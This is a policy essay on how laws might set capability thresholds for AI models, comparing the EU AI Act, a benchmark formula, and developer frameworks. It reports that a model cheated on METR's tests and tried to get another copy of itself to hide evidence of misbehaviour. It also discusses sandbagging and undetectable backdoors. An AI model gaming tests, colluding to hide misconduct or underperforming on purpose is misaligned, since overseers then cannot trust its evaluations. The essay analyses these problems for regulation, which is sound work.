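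Only some of these criteria concern what a model can do. The number of users, for example, indicates how far a problem might spread, and a model with few users could still be excellent at hacking. Designation is therefore a standard in Kaplow's sense, which officials apply to one model at a time. But the Commission can add benchmarks and change the thresholds by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, so the EU could adopt a proper capability threshold without rewriting the AI Act.

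### A formula for Europe

The Commission's research service has published a proposal for a rule based on tested capabilities, though the proposal doesn't represent the Commission's position. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) collects the scores of more than 30 models on four benchmarks. It then uses principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models, and treats the result as a measure of general ability.

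| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | science, with questions that can take an expert more than half an hour | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | difficult mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | programming | 1.98 |

To find a model's score, a tester writes each benchmark result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the benchmark's weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. The pass mark is the score of a reference model that the authorities choose. The proposal's example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99.

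An invented model that gets 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval has a score of

1.82 + 1.47 + 1.15 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 0.97

and falls just outside the rule. If it got 46% on GPQA-diamond, its score would be about 1.01 and the rule would cover it. A difference of one percentage point could easily be chance, because the proposed settings let a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Hobbhahn and colleagues would average three runs on most of the benchmarks, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

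The proposal is unusually complete. It specifies how to ask the model the questions and which tools to give it for longer programming tasks. Developers could run the tests themselves, but if the regulator got substantially better results using the same methods, the regulator's results would count. An expert group could help update the benchmarks, the pass mark and the instructions every six months.

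To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest ending the tests early if a model does badly. With their illustrative numbers, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. A model trained narrowly to break into computers might score 60% and never reach the programming tests. The proposal measures general ability because that is what matters under the AI Act, so it isn't meant to find such a model. A companion study, also for the Joint Research Centre, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks for particular risks, such as cyberattacks, but reports that those benchmarks are still in development.

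Stopping early also makes cheating easier, because a developer has to lower only one score. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training a model on the test questions to raise or lower its score. They also expect developers won't want customers to see a bad score. That concern may restrain a company with a public product, but not one that uses its model only internally or sells it quietly to a few customers who know what it can do.

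### The developers' own levels

AI developers have written thresholds for dangerous abilities in particular. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them, without human help, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
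- It can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that it had. In expert-led tests, the model that became GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the computer running the browser. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

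This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it is less clear that one browser and one operating system count as "many" systems. OpenAI treated its product as meeting the threshold despite that doubt. A company that would lose its foreign customers by meeting the threshold might have argued that two systems are not many, and a court could have agreed.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI sets thresholds in advance for some automated tests, but crossing one only indicates that a model may have reached a capability level. OpenAI therefore defines the levels, runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has reached a level and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can also lower its safeguards under certain conditions if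 a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons work similarly. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that a model at CB-1 could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had judged Opus 5 to be at the same level.

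MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision found that the decision rested mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts worked with the model. The strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance it gave them were not good enough. Such exercises probably reveal more about weapons development than a multiple-choice test does, but a second team with different experts might get a different result. According to the tracking site ConductAtlas, Anthropic also reworded CB-2 in version 3.3 of its policy, from helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing to substituting for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification. If a government reworded a licensing rule this way, exporters would want to know whether the threshold had changed.

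| | AI Act | Hobbhahn and colleagues | OpenAI's Critical cyber level | Anthropic's CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | matching the most advanced models | general ability | finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or inventing new attacks | replacing rare weapons experts |
| Test | unnamed benchmarks | named benchmarks | benchmarks and expert assessments | mostly exercises with people |
| Pass mark | none | the score of a reference model | none that decides the matter | none that decides the matter |
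| Who decides | the Commission, when it designates a model | the regulator, if it disagrees with the developer | OpenAI's leadership | Anthropic |
| Who can change it | the Commission | the regulator | OpenAI | Anthropic |

The developers' levels have one advantage over compute limits in that they don't depend on a model's size or history. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including Luna, the cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

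### 62.7% or 99.9%

Adding a pass mark to a rule is not enough if the test conditions can change a model's score by more than a third of the scale. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a test in which models play unfamiliar games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, which are the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves.

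The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations. "Effort" in the table is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
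|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If the legal limit were 80%, the rule would cover Astra at every setting in the Provider Adapter column but at none in the Standard column. Both sets of results are valid. ARC Prize explains that the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the help its developer built for it.

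People easily confuse the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The effect isn't limited to Astra, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for Sol in July.

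A regulator worried about misuse should generally count the higher score, since a foreign intelligence service can use the developer's features too. But the tester then depends on the developer. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's features preserve, and a developer who wanted a low score could leave such features out until after the test. Hobbhahn and colleagues don't require the best possible set-up, because they only need to rank models. Even a ranking can be wrong if a weak set-up holds some models back more than others.

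### Is GPT-5.6 Sol over a 24-hour limit?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose a law covered every model with a 50% time horizon of 24 hours or more.

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests would check. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

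| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Over 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | no |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | yes |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range | yes |

The three figures put the same model, doing the same tasks, on both sides of the limit. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust, but still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. An expert can reasonably combine evidence in that way, but an exporter applying a bare 24-hour limit couldn't.

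A drafter could write METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, into the law. That would settle which estimate to use, but the estimate's interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, which includes the 24-hour limit. The drafter would also have to decide which part of the interval must reach the limit. If the lower end had to reach it, the law would not cover Sol, whether METR counted cheating as failure or left it out. If the upper end were enough, the law would cover Sol in both cases.

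Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a measure of useful work, since an employer doesn't want a programmer who steals the answers. It makes much less sense for a law about hacking, because a model that breaks into the testing software has shown some of the ability that worries the government, but would score lower for it.

### What a failed test doesn't show

A model that breaks into a well-defended computer during a fair test has that capability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt, better tools or more attempts. OpenAI's framework therefore treats the result of any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

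Repeating the test helps less than one might expect. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack once in 200 attempts on average, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails 300 times in a row is

(199 ÷ 200)^300 ≈ 0.22

so a laboratory that made 300 attempts would have a 22% chance of seeing no success at all. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a better than 99% chance of at least one.

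A model might also perform below its ability in a test, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists as a subject for research. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. OpenAI's monitoring had found attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this, but said it might worry more about a future model with fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to hide them.

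A dishonest developer could hide an ability from testers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that someone who trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find without a secret key, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. This holds for any classifier if the tester can only send it inputs, and for some simple kinds even if the tester can read every weight.

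"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can later change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the model approves it. Like Rivest's scheme, the version that works for any classifier uses an authentication tool to hide something. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which normally prove who sent a message, so a tester would have to forge a signature to trigger it.

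The theorem is about classifiers, not the large language models that governments want to control, and it assumes a trainer who sets out to deceive, so it doesn't show that ordinary models have hidden abilities. Goldwasser and colleagues think that a cruder method, adding poisoned examples to the training data, probably leaves traces that a tester can find. But the theorem rules out a general guarantee that enough testing from outside will reveal everything a model can do.

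An inspector could check the training instead of the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this remedy, but in some of their constructions the trainer follows the prescribed method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. The inspector would therefore have to supply or verify those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the harder case in which the trainer provides expertise as well as computing power, as AI developers usually do.

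### How quickly a test wears out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of exceptionally difficult mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) put the best score at the set's launch in July 2025 at about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced a score of 98% for Astra, though the two scores are not exactly comparable because Epoch AI had corrected the set since its launch. With Astra's score so close to the maximum, the test can hardly distinguish it from a successor that is much better at mathematics.

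Benchmark saturation is a bigger problem for a relative threshold than for a fixed one. If a score of 50% marked the point at which a model became dangerous, the test would still work when every new model scored 98%. But the AI Act's definition is relative to the most advanced models, so it needs a test that can tell them apart. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three best models were within one percentage point of its ceiling. They already suspected that HumanEval, one of the four benchmarks in their formula, no longer distinguished the leading models. A model with perfect scores on all four would get only 4.90 on the formula, however far ahead of the others it was. Raising a relative threshold, like raising a compute limit, also exempts some models that are as capable as they were before.

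The questions and answers in public tests can also end up in training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra also did well on that test, and used two previously unknown flaws in doing so. Success on a public test is therefore weaker evidence of ability than it looks, unless the tester also has fresh tasks. But if an official test is secret, developers can't check their own models against it before applying for a licence.

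### Margins, safeguards and outside testers

Capability thresholds can still be useful. One remedy is to set the legal limit well below the level that the government fears. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some protections before a model reaches its critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels in certain areas. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level and tightened its controls before it had finished testing. For suspected sandbagging, its framework allows a cautious upper estimate in place of the measured result. Such margins also cover more harmless models. That may be acceptable when the consequence is stricter security, but much less so when every foreign customer loses access, as in June 2026.

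Testers can also switch the safeguards off. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available tools, and for fine-tuning it if the company plans to release the weights. The company's cyber results for Astra come from a version with special access for defenders, not the one ordinary customers get. Testing without safeguards is the right approach for a rule about weights, since whoever has the weights can remove the refusals. For a model that customers reach only over the internet, a regulator might reasonably test it both with and without safeguards, because they also determine what a customer can do.

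Outside testers reduce the conflict of interest only if they are free to publish. METR had access to Sol's full reasoning and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. A statute could guarantee testers both access and the right to report, which a voluntary arrangement can't.

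The most practical approach may be to test only models above a compute threshold and control those with dangerous capabilities. A large but harmless model would then not be controlled, but a distilled model might fall below the threshold and never be tested.

OpenAI's framework also applies to distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in ability, and to existing models when the company plans to publish the weights or allow fine-tuning. A law could require a new test on the same occasions. The trigger for distilled models is circular, since somebody has to notice the gain before the duty to test for it begins. Publishing weights is a much clearer event, and it is the last point at which a test result can change what happens.
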